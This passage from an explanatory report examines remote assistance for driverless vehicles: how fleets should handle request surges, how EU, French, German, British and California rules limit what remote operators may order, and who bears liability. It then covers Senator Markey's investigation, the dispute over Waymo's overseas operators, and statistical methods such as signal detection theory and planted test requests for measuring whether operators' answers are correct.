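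**Letting vehicles make more decisions on their own** reduces the number of requests. In a surge, a needless request also delays everyone behind it, which justifies a higher alert threshold. If this delay raised the harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 10 in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 34%. Vehicles could stop requesting precautionary checks as the queue lengthens, while still sending alerts about things like injured people, where a miss is far worse. If even a correct answer would come too late, the vehicle should look for a safe place to pull over instead of waiting in the lane.

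In something like a power cut, the company should start with shared answers and fewer precautionary requests, which reduce the load fastest, and rank the remaining requests to protect urgent cases. But vehicles will eventually meet an emergency that their designers did not foresee, and then the only remaining choice is to take vehicles off the road. The company has to make that choice early, because in the hypothetical surge the wait at the back of the queue passes five minutes in less than three minutes. The software should therefore stop accepting new trips when the queue reaches a set length, without waiting for a manager to notice.

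## Legal duties and operator qualifications

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require companies to describe how they decide how many remote assistants must be available. California does not set a minimum number per vehicle. Lawmakers have been more specific about who may answer an alert and what that person may tell the vehicle to do.

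| | EU | France | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may answer | A "remote intervention operator"; each country can add requirements | An authorised person with a licence for that category of vehicle | A technical supervisor with an engineering qualification | A person with a driving licence, certified for that type of request |
| What they may order | A stop, a manoeuvre the ADS proposed, a new route | The same, and manoeuvres of their own | A manoeuvre the vehicle proposed, or deactivation | Advice, new goals or a controlled stop |
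| What the vehicle must send | Warnings of major faults and ODD exits, and views inside and outside | EU rules for approved types | Proposed manoeuvres and the data to judge them | Its location and status |
| What the company must record | The ADS's requests and the operator's inputs | EU rules for approved types | When supervisors released manoeuvres | Sensor data before a collision, and each assistant's certifications |
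| Who is responsible for a wrong answer | The manufacturer must plan for operator errors | The ADS stays responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre | The vehicle's keeper must insure the supervisor | The manufacturer receives the notice of a traffic violation |

### What a European operator may order

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicle types and leaves each country to regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic. Under the regulation, the remote operator "shall not drive", and the ADS always performs the whole dynamic driving task. The operator may switch the ADS on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route or stops, and help passengers. If the vehicle is stationary, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also request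 that the ADS move the stopped vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

Motional's pickup-area example fits these rules well, because the vehicle stops and proposes lane changes, and the agent then approves them. Tesla's operators would exceed the role the rules allow when they took direct control. An operator could not confirm a manoeuvre for a vehicle that requests help early and keeps moving, which would remove some of the benefit of asking early.

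The question about the school bus in Austin is harder to classify, because none of the listed tasks covers telling the ADS a fact about the road. A company could argue that the agent's "No" confirmed the ADS's plan to drive on, but then the agent was approving a manoeuvre and should have been shown that manoeuvre.

Regulation 2026/481, an amendment from the European Commission (2026), adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a prepared car park. These requirements apply in addition to the general ones.

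French law gives operators more freedom. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, they may instruct the ADS to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or acknowledge one it proposes. The ministry distinguishes an instruction from a pure command because the ADS must keep people safe while carrying out an instruction. A separate supervisor checks that operators follow the procedures.

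Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, relies more on the technical supervisor approving manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. A vehicle that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even one that came from the supervisor. The supervisor's engineering qualification probably helps most when a sensor or brake has failed, and is less obviously useful for working out whether a van is parked or queueing.

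Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places most duties on companies. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations, so it does not list permitted tasks as the EU does.

### Confirming that a vehicle may leave a stop

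Under the EU regulation, a vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after the ADS's self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The same kind of confirmation is required before the ADS resumes normal driving after a crash. For example, a self-check could be enough if a shuttle stopped because dirt covered a camera, but an operator may be better at judging whether a flooded road is passable.

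This rule would probably not have helped in Austin. The Waymo vehicle had apparently stopped for the bus during ordinary driving, without a fault or an ODD exit, so there was no minimal risk condition to leave.

If a manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the EU regulation also requires the vehicle to let passengers call the operator through an audiovisual link and to show the operator the cabin and the surroundings. The operator must be able to open a powered passenger door. Motional's agents have no access to cabin cameras, so the company would have to give them a view of the cabin if it relied on them in an EU-approved vehicle.

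### Assistants and drivers in California

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the requirements for remote staff also apply to vehicles in commercial service.

A remote driver needs an individual permit and must have held a driving licence for three years. In that time, the driver must have had no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten years also rules a person out. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and certification from the company, but does not need a permit or a clean driving record.

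The California DMV first proposed permits for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped them after commenters objected that assistants don't perform the driving task. The DMV also thought permits would burden companies because these staff change jobs often. Under Koopman's test, which is whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, performing the driving task is the wrong basis for deciding who needs a permit. But a driving record mainly shows how someone behaves at the wheel, and a person with a speeding ticket may be good at reading a bus's warning lights. Testing assistants on the questions they will answer seems more useful than checking their driving records.

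The distinction could affect the agents who use Waymo's tool for clearing a fast lane. California's definition of a remote driver follows J3016, so these agents would need permits if the DMV decided that using the tool counted as driving.

In California, remote assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also follow police instructions during a traffic stop. Since July 2026, companies that apply to test light driverless vehicles have had to certify that staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The staff must know the vehicle's situation. If emergency officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to avoid it.

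These limits address the slow hotline answers during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, but answering a call in 30 seconds doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will move soon.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each one lasted and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew. The definition covers a driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by someone on site or a remote driver. A vehicle that waits 20 minutes in a lane for a remote assistant and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to count. San Francisco's figures for the power cut include far more stalled vehicles than retrievals, so reports based on this definition could miss most of the delay caused by a shortage of remote assistants.

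### Responsibility for a wrong answer

If a police officer in California sees a vehicle break a traffic law in autonomous mode, the officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to the California State Assembly, the manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving was dangerous. The DMV's only formal sanction used to be suspending or revoking the permit. It can now also reduce a manufacturer's fleet size or operating hours, or require a person in the vehicle.

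In a case like Austin's, the company would therefore receive a notice, and the agent who answered "No" would not. This is close to what Koopman wants, and it gives the company a reason to ask clearer questions. It does not settle who would pay compensation if the vehicle had hit a child.

In Europe, approval authorities must assess the risk of errors and misunderstandings by the remote operator, and manufacturers must consider scenarios in which the operator is absent. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to argue later that an operator's wrong answer was unforeseeable. Under the French ministry's non-binding analysis, the ADS remains responsible for carrying out a manoeuvre even when an operator has instructed or acknowledged it. This analysis fits a case where the vehicle hits a cyclist on an approved path better than one where it passes a school bus because an operator misread the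 bus's lights.

Germany requires the vehicle's keeper to have liability insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. This protects injured people and spares the supervisor a ruinous claim, but someone still has to determine what went wrong.

Investigators need records to explain an operator's mistake. The EU regulation requires a recorder to store the ADS's requests and the operator's inputs, which in Austin would have preserved the question and the "No". California defines its data recorder as one that captures the condition and operation of the vehicle's sensors for 30 seconds before a collision, but there was no collision in Austin. Even the European record might not explain the mistake unless it included the images the agent saw, so a careful company would also keep those, with the time of each.

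Cruise's experience shows why regulators should not depend on a company's own presentation of its records. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian for 20 feet after a human driver knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

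### Senator Markey's investigation and US federal law

No US federal standard governs remote assistance, according to a 2026 investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Federal regulators can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, and companies must report crashes to NHTSA. But the crash reporting requirement may not cover cases where a remote operator's wrong answer causes a traffic violation without a crash, as happened in Austin.

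Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026, and his office later asked for more detail. All seven refused to disclose how often remote operators help their vehicles. Markey's office regards this figure as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are.

The figure would be useful, particularly for judging whether a centre has enough staff, but without more detail it would be a poor measure of autonomy. Waymo's vehicles sometimes request help when they could proceed without it, so a cautious company might report more requests than a careless one. The companies could publish how many requests their vehicles send per mile, how many an agent answers before the vehicle moves, and how many of those answers are wrong.

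Markey's office also suggests that safeguards should depend on whether the vehicle has a safety driver. This is sensible, since a safety driver can brake if a remote operator gives a bad answer. The office's report urges policymakers to make remote assistance meet clear safety benchmarks, but it does not propose a bill.

### Overseas operators and US licences

Half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence instead of a US one. None of the other six companies uses overseas operators. Markey's office found only one other exception to US licences, at Motional, where a few agents could not get a licence because of a physical disability.

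Markey's office makes three main arguments against Waymo's policy: a foreign licence doesn't show that someone has learned US road rules, distance can delay or interrupt communication, and foreign laws may protect data less well. Waymo replied that network infrastructure matters more than distance, but Markey's office pointed out that Waymo's latency is higher for the Philippines than for its US centres.

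The extra latency is small compared with the time an agent takes to answer, so the stronger objection is about road rules. Someone who learned to drive outside the US may not know what a US road sign requires. But a US licence is only a rough test of that knowledge, because someone licensed in Michigan may have to answer an alert from a vehicle in Texas, and may have taken the written test 20 years ago. Training agents on the rules of each city where the vehicles drive would address the problem more directly.

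No published study compares the answers of US and overseas agents, or of agents with and without US licences. In the Austin case, which is sometimes cited in this dispute, the agent was in Michigan, so the error cannot be blamed on an overseas location. Markey's office did question whether the agent had a US licence, but a single case cannot show which group makes more mistakes. Waymo could compare the groups by giving them the same recorded requests and having reviewers assess the answers without knowing who gave them.

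Motional's exception shows another weakness of a licence requirement. A licence tests whether a person can physically drive as well as whether they know the rules, and an assistant needs only the second. California's rule would exclude someone who cannot drive because of a disability but can read a road scene perfectly well. Yet it names no country or state for the licence, so a Philippine licence appears to satisfy its wording. (Companies must record where each licence was issued.)

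A California bill, SB 1246, would be stricter. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the licence rule an arbitrary geographic restriction and objected to treating the two jobs alike.

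The location and licence rule covers only remote drivers in both the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, and the summary in the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. That narrower rule would not apply to Waymo's overseas assistants unless their work counted as driving. The digest also includes a duty to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. The versions would have very different effects on hiring, so anyone planning a centre for California would need to check the bill's final status and wording.

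### Training and voluntary guidance

California requires remote assistants to be trained before they answer requests. They first learn about the automated driving system, the tools and when to escalate a problem, and the company assesses them. They then train for a particular type of request and can answer only the types the company has certified them for. The company must keep a current list of these certifications and send the DMV any material change to the training course within ten business days.

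The rules for assistants do not set a pass mark, a number of practice hours or a date for retraining. A company could therefore certify someone after a short quiz on school buses, if it could defend the quiz as a sufficient test of readiness. Practice on recorded events in a simulator would be more convincing, especially if some recordings required the trainee to refuse the vehicle's plan or admit that the picture was unclear, because trainees who see only routine requests may learn that the right answer is nearly always "Yes".

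Companies should retrain agents when the work changes, as well as on a regular schedule. Unusual static obstacles once accounted for most of Motional's remote interactions but fell to a small share within about four years, so an agent trained at the start would need fresh practice. A new city, a new tool or a serious mistake would be a good reason to test agents again. Agents need to practice rare requests most often, because they seldom handle them in their ordinary work.

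Two voluntary documents deal directly with remote operation: a 2023 best practice on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and BSI Flex 1887 (2025), British guidance on human factors. Neither is legally binding by itself.

Voluntary guidance can still affect whether a company gets a permit. California requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are acceptably safe. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must describe what triggers remote assistance, what data the assistant sees, the assistant's training, and the response times and latencies. The California DMV based the main elements of the safety case on AVSC practices, but it doesn't prescribe one standard. Companies must explain which standards and practices they used. An applicant that cites the AVSC or British guidance should therefore be ready to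 show how its operators follow it.

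## Testing whether operators decide well

A company can train and certify every operator as the rules require and still not know how often their answers are right. To measure that, it first has to decide what the right answer to each request was, and it can't judge this from the outcome alone.

### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a parked van just before a bend and requests permission to cross a solid line. The operator approves, and no car comes. The approval was still wrong, because the operator could not see round the bend. If a car comes round it during one in 50 such manoeuvres, the other 49 bad approvals will look like good ones. A good approval can also end badly, as when an operator checks a long, empty road and approves a path, but a cyclist then shoots out of a driveway.

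The company should judge a decision by what the operator could have known at the time, and separately record whether the answer was true. If glare hides a van's brake lights and the operator reports that the van is parked when it is queueing, the answer is false, but the only answer the picture justified was "cannot tell". The company needs both checks because if it looks only at whether answers are true, it will retrain the operator and leave the camera as it is, and if it looks only at whether they were reasonable, it may never notice the glare.

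Two experienced reviewers could judge each decision separately, using the images the operator had and without knowing how the trip ended. Reviewers who know the outcome may blame someone for a sensible decision that turned out badly, as the managers at the dairy did. A third reviewer can settle disagreements, and someone else can check the facts against later footage, such as footage of the van pulling away when the light changed.

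Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly fail one correct answer in 1,000, they will report about 30 errors in 30,000 answers even if the operators made none. Every apparent error and a sample of the passed answers therefore need a second review.

It can also be hard to tell whether the vehicle needed help. In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) argued that nobody can be certain of this in every case unless an expert reviews each stop. Experimenters can avoid the problem by creating the failures themselves. Jiang and colleagues built failures into their simulated tunnels, so they could compare the time of each intervention with a known failure point. A company could also run its driving software in simulation from the moment of a request, leaving the request unanswered, to see whether the vehicle would have moved off without help. The result would depend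 on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | The share of requests needing action in which the operator acted correctly | An operator who always acts can score well |
| False-alarm rate | The share of requests needing no action in which the operator acted | An operator who never acts scores perfectly |
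| Time to a correct answer | Seconds from the request to a correct answer | The average hides a few very long waits |
| Unnecessary interventions | The number per shift or per 1,000 miles | It rises with the number of requests, even if judgement stays the same |
| Escalation errors | Emergencies an operator kept, and routine requests passed on needlessly | A single total hides which of the two happened |
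| Workload | Operators' own ratings of effort | A low rating may mean the operator isn't looking closely |
| Awareness | The share of questions about the scene that operators answer correctly | Operators' own ratings of awareness are a poor substitute |

The company should measure response time only for correct answers, because an operator who wrongly clicks "Yes" after two seconds would otherwise improve the average. It should also report the slowest 5% of correct answers, because those leave a vehicle standing in a lane.

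### Separating judgement from willingness to act

Suppose a company tests an operator on 200 recorded requests from vehicles that have stopped behind a lorry. In 100 of them the lorry has broken down, and the operator should suggest a way round. In the other 100 the lorry is queueing, and the operator should wait. The operator suggests a way round in 90 of the first group and 20 of the second, which gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

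Signal detection theory turns these rates into two numbers. It assumes that each scene gives the operator an impression of how likely the lorry is to have broken down. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger when the lorry has broken down than when it hasn't. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The operator acts when the impression is stronger than some cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages.

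The formulas use z, which converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The position with 90% of the curve below it is z(0.90) = 1.28, and z(0.20) = −0.84. So

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22.

A d′ of 0 would mean the operator could not tell the two kinds of lorry apart. The negative c means this operator leans slightly towards acting.

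A low d′ is a reason to improve what the operator sees or knows, for example with a better camera view, a replay or practice on similar scenes. A badly placed c is a reason to change instructions, incentives or the default answer. The table shows what each change might do. Its last column assumes that 5% of stops need help and, as in the discussion of alert thresholds, that a needless action does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19.

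| Operator | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Harm per 1,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 2.12 | −0.22 | 90% | 20% | 285 |
| With a neutral cut-off | 2.12 | 0 | 86% | 14% | 274 |
| More reluctant to act | 2.12 | 0.50 | 71% | 6% | 329 |
| With a better view | 3.00 | −0.22 | 96% | 10% | 136 |

In this example, the best possible instructions would reduce harm by about 4%, while the better view would more than halve it. The neutral cut-off is best only because the 19-to-1 odds against a vehicle needing help happen to cancel the extra harm of a miss. On a fast road where a miss was 99 times as bad as a needless action, the best c would be about −0.78, and the operator would catch 97% of the broken-down lorries and act needlessly for 39% of the others.

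With 200 recordings, the true d′ could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 2.6, and the true c from −0.44 to 0, so the company should not retrain an operator because of a c of −0.22. If an operator has a perfect hit rate, d′ and c can't be calculated, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each number of trials.

Half of the lorries in the test had broken down, compared with perhaps one in 20 in ordinary work. People tend to act less readily when the thing they are looking for is rare, so the test's c may make operators look readier to act than they are on shift. d′ should differ less between the test and ordinary work.

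### How many answers it takes to find rare errors

Some errors are serious enough that even one in 1,000 is too many, and a short test cannot rule them out. If operators make an error with probability p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)^n. An error rate that would produce a perfect run less than 5% of the time is hard to believe after one. Setting the chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

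(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 correct answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 answers without an error. If one of the answers is wrong, it needs about 47,000. An agent who answered one request a minute for seven hours a day would take 71 working days to give 30,000 answers.

To measure how often operators make a particular error, a company can use only the requests where that error was possible. If it is worried about operators sending vehicles round lorries that are queueing, requests about broken-down lorries don't help. If a tenth of requests involve a queue, the company needs 300,000 requests to collect 30,000 relevant answers.

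The answers also have to be independent. If a company shows 300 recordings to 100 operators, it collects 30,000 answers but tests only 300 scenes. Even if every answer is correct, scenes that every operator would misjudge could still make up about 1% of requests.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety records companies quote. In its letter to Markey, Nuro reported more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. That is good evidence that the rate of such incidents is below about one per 570,000 miles, but Nuro did not state how often its remote assistants helped, so the record is not evidence about them.

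### Five ways to test decisions

| Method | What it can show | Realism | Sample | Do operators know it is a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator experiment | Whether a change causes better decisions | Artificial traffic, but it reacts to the answer | Usually a few dozen people | Yes |
| Replay of recorded requests | How well operators judge real scenes | Real pictures, but the scene cannot react | Hundreds or thousands of scenes | Yes |
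| Planted test requests | How well operators decide during ordinary work | Close to live work | A few per operator per shift | They know that tests happen, but not when |
| Live audit | How good the real answers were | Complete | Limited by reviewers' time | Usually not at the time |
| Human reliability analysis | Which conditions are likely to cause errors | Depends on the analysts' assumptions | No answers needed | Does not apply |

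A simulator is the safest place to stage a dangerous event, such as a child stepping into the road while the operator is typing. It also allows a fair comparison of two designs if the experimenters assign operators to them at random. But detecting small improvements requires large samples. A company needs about 2,300 answers for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Most published experiments on remote operation are far smaller, which is one reason researchers report times and awareness scores more often than serious errors.

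Replaying recorded events is cheaper, and later footage often shows the correct answer. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events and could also test them on recordings they haven't seen. May Mobility finds past sessions that an agent could have handled better and turns them into simulations. This is a good way to teach, but a test made up only of such sessions cannot show how often agents fail.

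Operators who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual. Companies can avoid this by using **planted requests**, which are recorded scenes added to the live queue with no vehicle waiting for the answer. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If one request in 200 is planted, an operator who answers 400 a day will get two of them, and 50 operators will produce 3,000 test answers in 30 days. The software should stop planting requests when real vehicles are queueing. Operators also must not be able to recognise the recordings as old, since a street with last year's roadworks would reveal the test. None of the seven companies told Markey that they used this method.

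A live audit checks answers that operators gave on the job, but a small one will probably miss rare errors. If 10 of 100,000 answers are wrong and reviewers check 1,000 at random, they have a 90% chance of finding none. They will find more errors by choosing sessions with warning signs, such as an answer given in under two seconds or a vehicle that braked hard after moving off. The company needs both random and targeted audits, because only the random ones can be used to estimate an error rate.

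**Human reliability analysis**, which engineers developed for places such as nuclear plants, estimates the chance of human error from the conditions people work in, called performance shaping factors. Many methods start with a basic error rate and multiply it for each condition that makes the task harder. In an invented example, an error rate of one in 1,000 might double under time pressure and rise fivefold with a poor display, which gives one in 100.

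Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, adapt this approach to remote operators. They divide the factors into four groups, covering the organisation and system design, the individual, the situation, and the team. Operator-to-vehicle ratios, for example, are in the organisation and design group, while latency and ambiguous scenes are in the situation group. They also treat the ADS as a team member with its own factors, such as worn sensors or a shortage of computing power, which correspond to fatigue in an operator.

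Their model divides an operator's work into information, decision and action. This helps when investigating a wrong "No", because the operator may have missed a light in the picture, misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong button, and each error needs a different remedy.

The paper contains no error rates for remote operators, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that validation is still difficult because there is so little data. An error rate such as one in 100 would therefore be a guess, even if a formula produced it. The list of factors is more useful for deciding what to record with each answer. If a company logs the hour of the shift, queue length, latency and picture quality, it can later check whether errors cluster under the conditions that analysts expect.

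### What the companies measure

None of the companies gave Markey an error rate for its operators, but most described how they look for errors.

Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time. Team leads hold monthly coaching sessions and use sampled events to find gaps in agents' knowledge. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before taking live requests again. This protects the next vehicle, but it also gives agents a reason not to report their mistakes. Supervisors, working through vendor partners and with Waymo's programme managers, check the work of agents in the Philippines. Reviewers from outside the vendor should recheck some of those scores, since a vendor has an interest in its staff doing well.

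Tesla's remote assistance leads audit randomly chosen help requests and check whether the operator took the correct action. Operators with a gap in their knowledge leave active duty for coaching. Tesla also audits selected sessions every week. The random audits could produce an error rate if Tesla published the number of cases and the standard its leads apply.

May Mobility checks its agents' performance using a database of interactions, and managers also watch agents at work. An agent who handles a session poorly gets individual counselling, and the company may dismiss someone whose errors persist. It doesn't keep the raw data streamed to agents once a session ends, but it does record their screens. A reviewer would need those recordings to judge an answer by what the agent saw.

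Motional evaluates performance partly by "successful completion of assistance interactions" and by the time an agent takes to connect and resolve a request. Completion is a weak measure of judgement. In Austin, the agent answered the question about the school bus and the vehicle drove on, so a system that counted only completed requests could have recorded a success. (Motional may define success more strictly in its internal rules.)

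Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the tool. Interiano says the company investigates how user errors happened and may change its tools or procedures in response. This makes it less likely to blame a specialist for an error caused by a confusing display. Aurora's rules also require a safety analysis after a crash "with a remote assistance session active". Read literally, that requirement would not cover a crash 20 seconds after a specialist gave bad advice and closed the session. Zoox says it regularly tests and audits its tacticians but doesn't explain how, and Nuro describes its reviews only in general terms.

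Outside checks have so far concentrated on procedures. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD auditors had reviewed its training and working practices, spent several days at a site, and confirmed that the programme follows the AVSC's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful because a company with poor training and no records could not have passed. But Waymo gives no error rate in its announcement, and an agent can follow every procedure and still misread a brake light. A future audit could have outside reviewers score a random sample of agents' answers.

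### What outsiders cannot judge without intervention rates

An error rate alone would not show how much risk remote operators add, because the risk also depends on how often they answer requests. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in February 2026 that its vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose 1% of operators' answers are wrong. If operators answered one request per 1,000 miles, they would give about 40 wrong answers a week. At one request per 100 miles, they would give about 400. Both request rates are invented, because all seven companies refused to disclose the real ones to Markey's office.

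Five of the companies gave some explanation:

- **Waymo** considers the raw number immaterial, since its vehicles resolve most requests themselves, and says that competitors could learn about its engineering progress and plans for growth.
- **May Mobility** says its rate changes constantly and that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead.
- **Tesla** refers to trade secrets and its competitive position.
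- **Nuro** cites security, privacy and proprietary information.
- **Aurora** says that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures. It offered a private briefing on confidential details.

Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a reason.

May Mobility's objection is the strongest, because one company might count every request and another only those that a person answered. A regulator could solve this by defining which requests to count. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold figures for each city and hour from the public than to withhold an annual total from a regulator.

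Waymo has released related figures at its own discretion. It first claimed confidentiality for data on its vehicles' stops during San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, but then disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The vehicles resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo said it still claimed confidentiality for other stoppage data.

The disclosure also shows that only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area during those hours, so the county's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis almost certainly counts stops, with some vehicles included more than once. Even as a count of stops, the figure doesn't show how many vehicles were waiting for an agent, because it includes ordinary traffic delays.

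Crash reports provide only some of the missing evidence on how well operators decide. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla, in a filing with NHTSA, classified one of its crashes as a remote operator collision. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether one such collision is a lot without knowing how many times its operators have taken control. Near misses would be more informative because there should be more of them, but Waymo and May Mobility treated the information Markey requested about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance as confidential. Motional said it had had none.

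California's new rules won't show how often remote assistants answer correctly either. According to the California State Assembly, the rules end reports on disengagements, in which a test vehicle left autonomous mode. Companies must instead report immobilised vehicles, including what they tried before someone moved the vehicle manually. These reports will reveal some cases in which remote assistance failed to free a vehicle, but not those in which a vehicle drove on after a wrong answer. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* does not list the rate of correct answers among the things a safety case must describe.

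### A minimum test for one request type

The plan below tests how operators handle requests to cross a solid line and pass a stopped vehicle. An operator makes an error by approving the request when the vehicle ahead is only queueing or when the operator cannot see enough of the oncoming lane. The sample sizes are a reasonable minimum rather than an established standard.

1. **Write down the correct answers first.** Reviewers do this as described above, and "Cannot tell" counts as correct when the view is blocked.
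2. **Choose 400 recordings that the operators have not seen.** Draw 200 at random from past requests where approval was right and 200 from those where it was wrong. If too few of the second kind exist, stage some and report their results separately.
3. **Have 40 operators answer 100 each,** mixed with other types of request. Each recording then gets 10 answers, which helps to separate a weak operator from a scene that misleads nearly everyone. Report d′, c and the time to a correct answer.
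4. **Plant similar recordings in the live queue for a month.** If operators make clearly more mistakes than they did in the announced test, look first at workload, fatigue and the pressure to answer quickly.
5. **Check every live approval automatically.** Software can flag cases where the vehicle ahead moved off within 30 seconds, or where the ADS refused the path or braked hard. Reviewers examine all of these, along with 500 unflagged approvals chosen at random each month.
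6. **Decide in advance what a bad result will change.** For example, the company might require a second reader if operators wrongly approve more than 1% of the planted scenes where they should refuse. Repeat the test after a change to the display, the question or the driving software, and before starting service in a new city.

Step 3 tests only 200 scenes where approval is wrong, so even a perfect score could miss a problem that affects up to 1.5% of such scenes. Only the live checks in step 5 could provide evidence for a rate as low as one in 10,000, and only after reviewers had used the unflagged sample to confirm that the software was not missing bad approvals.
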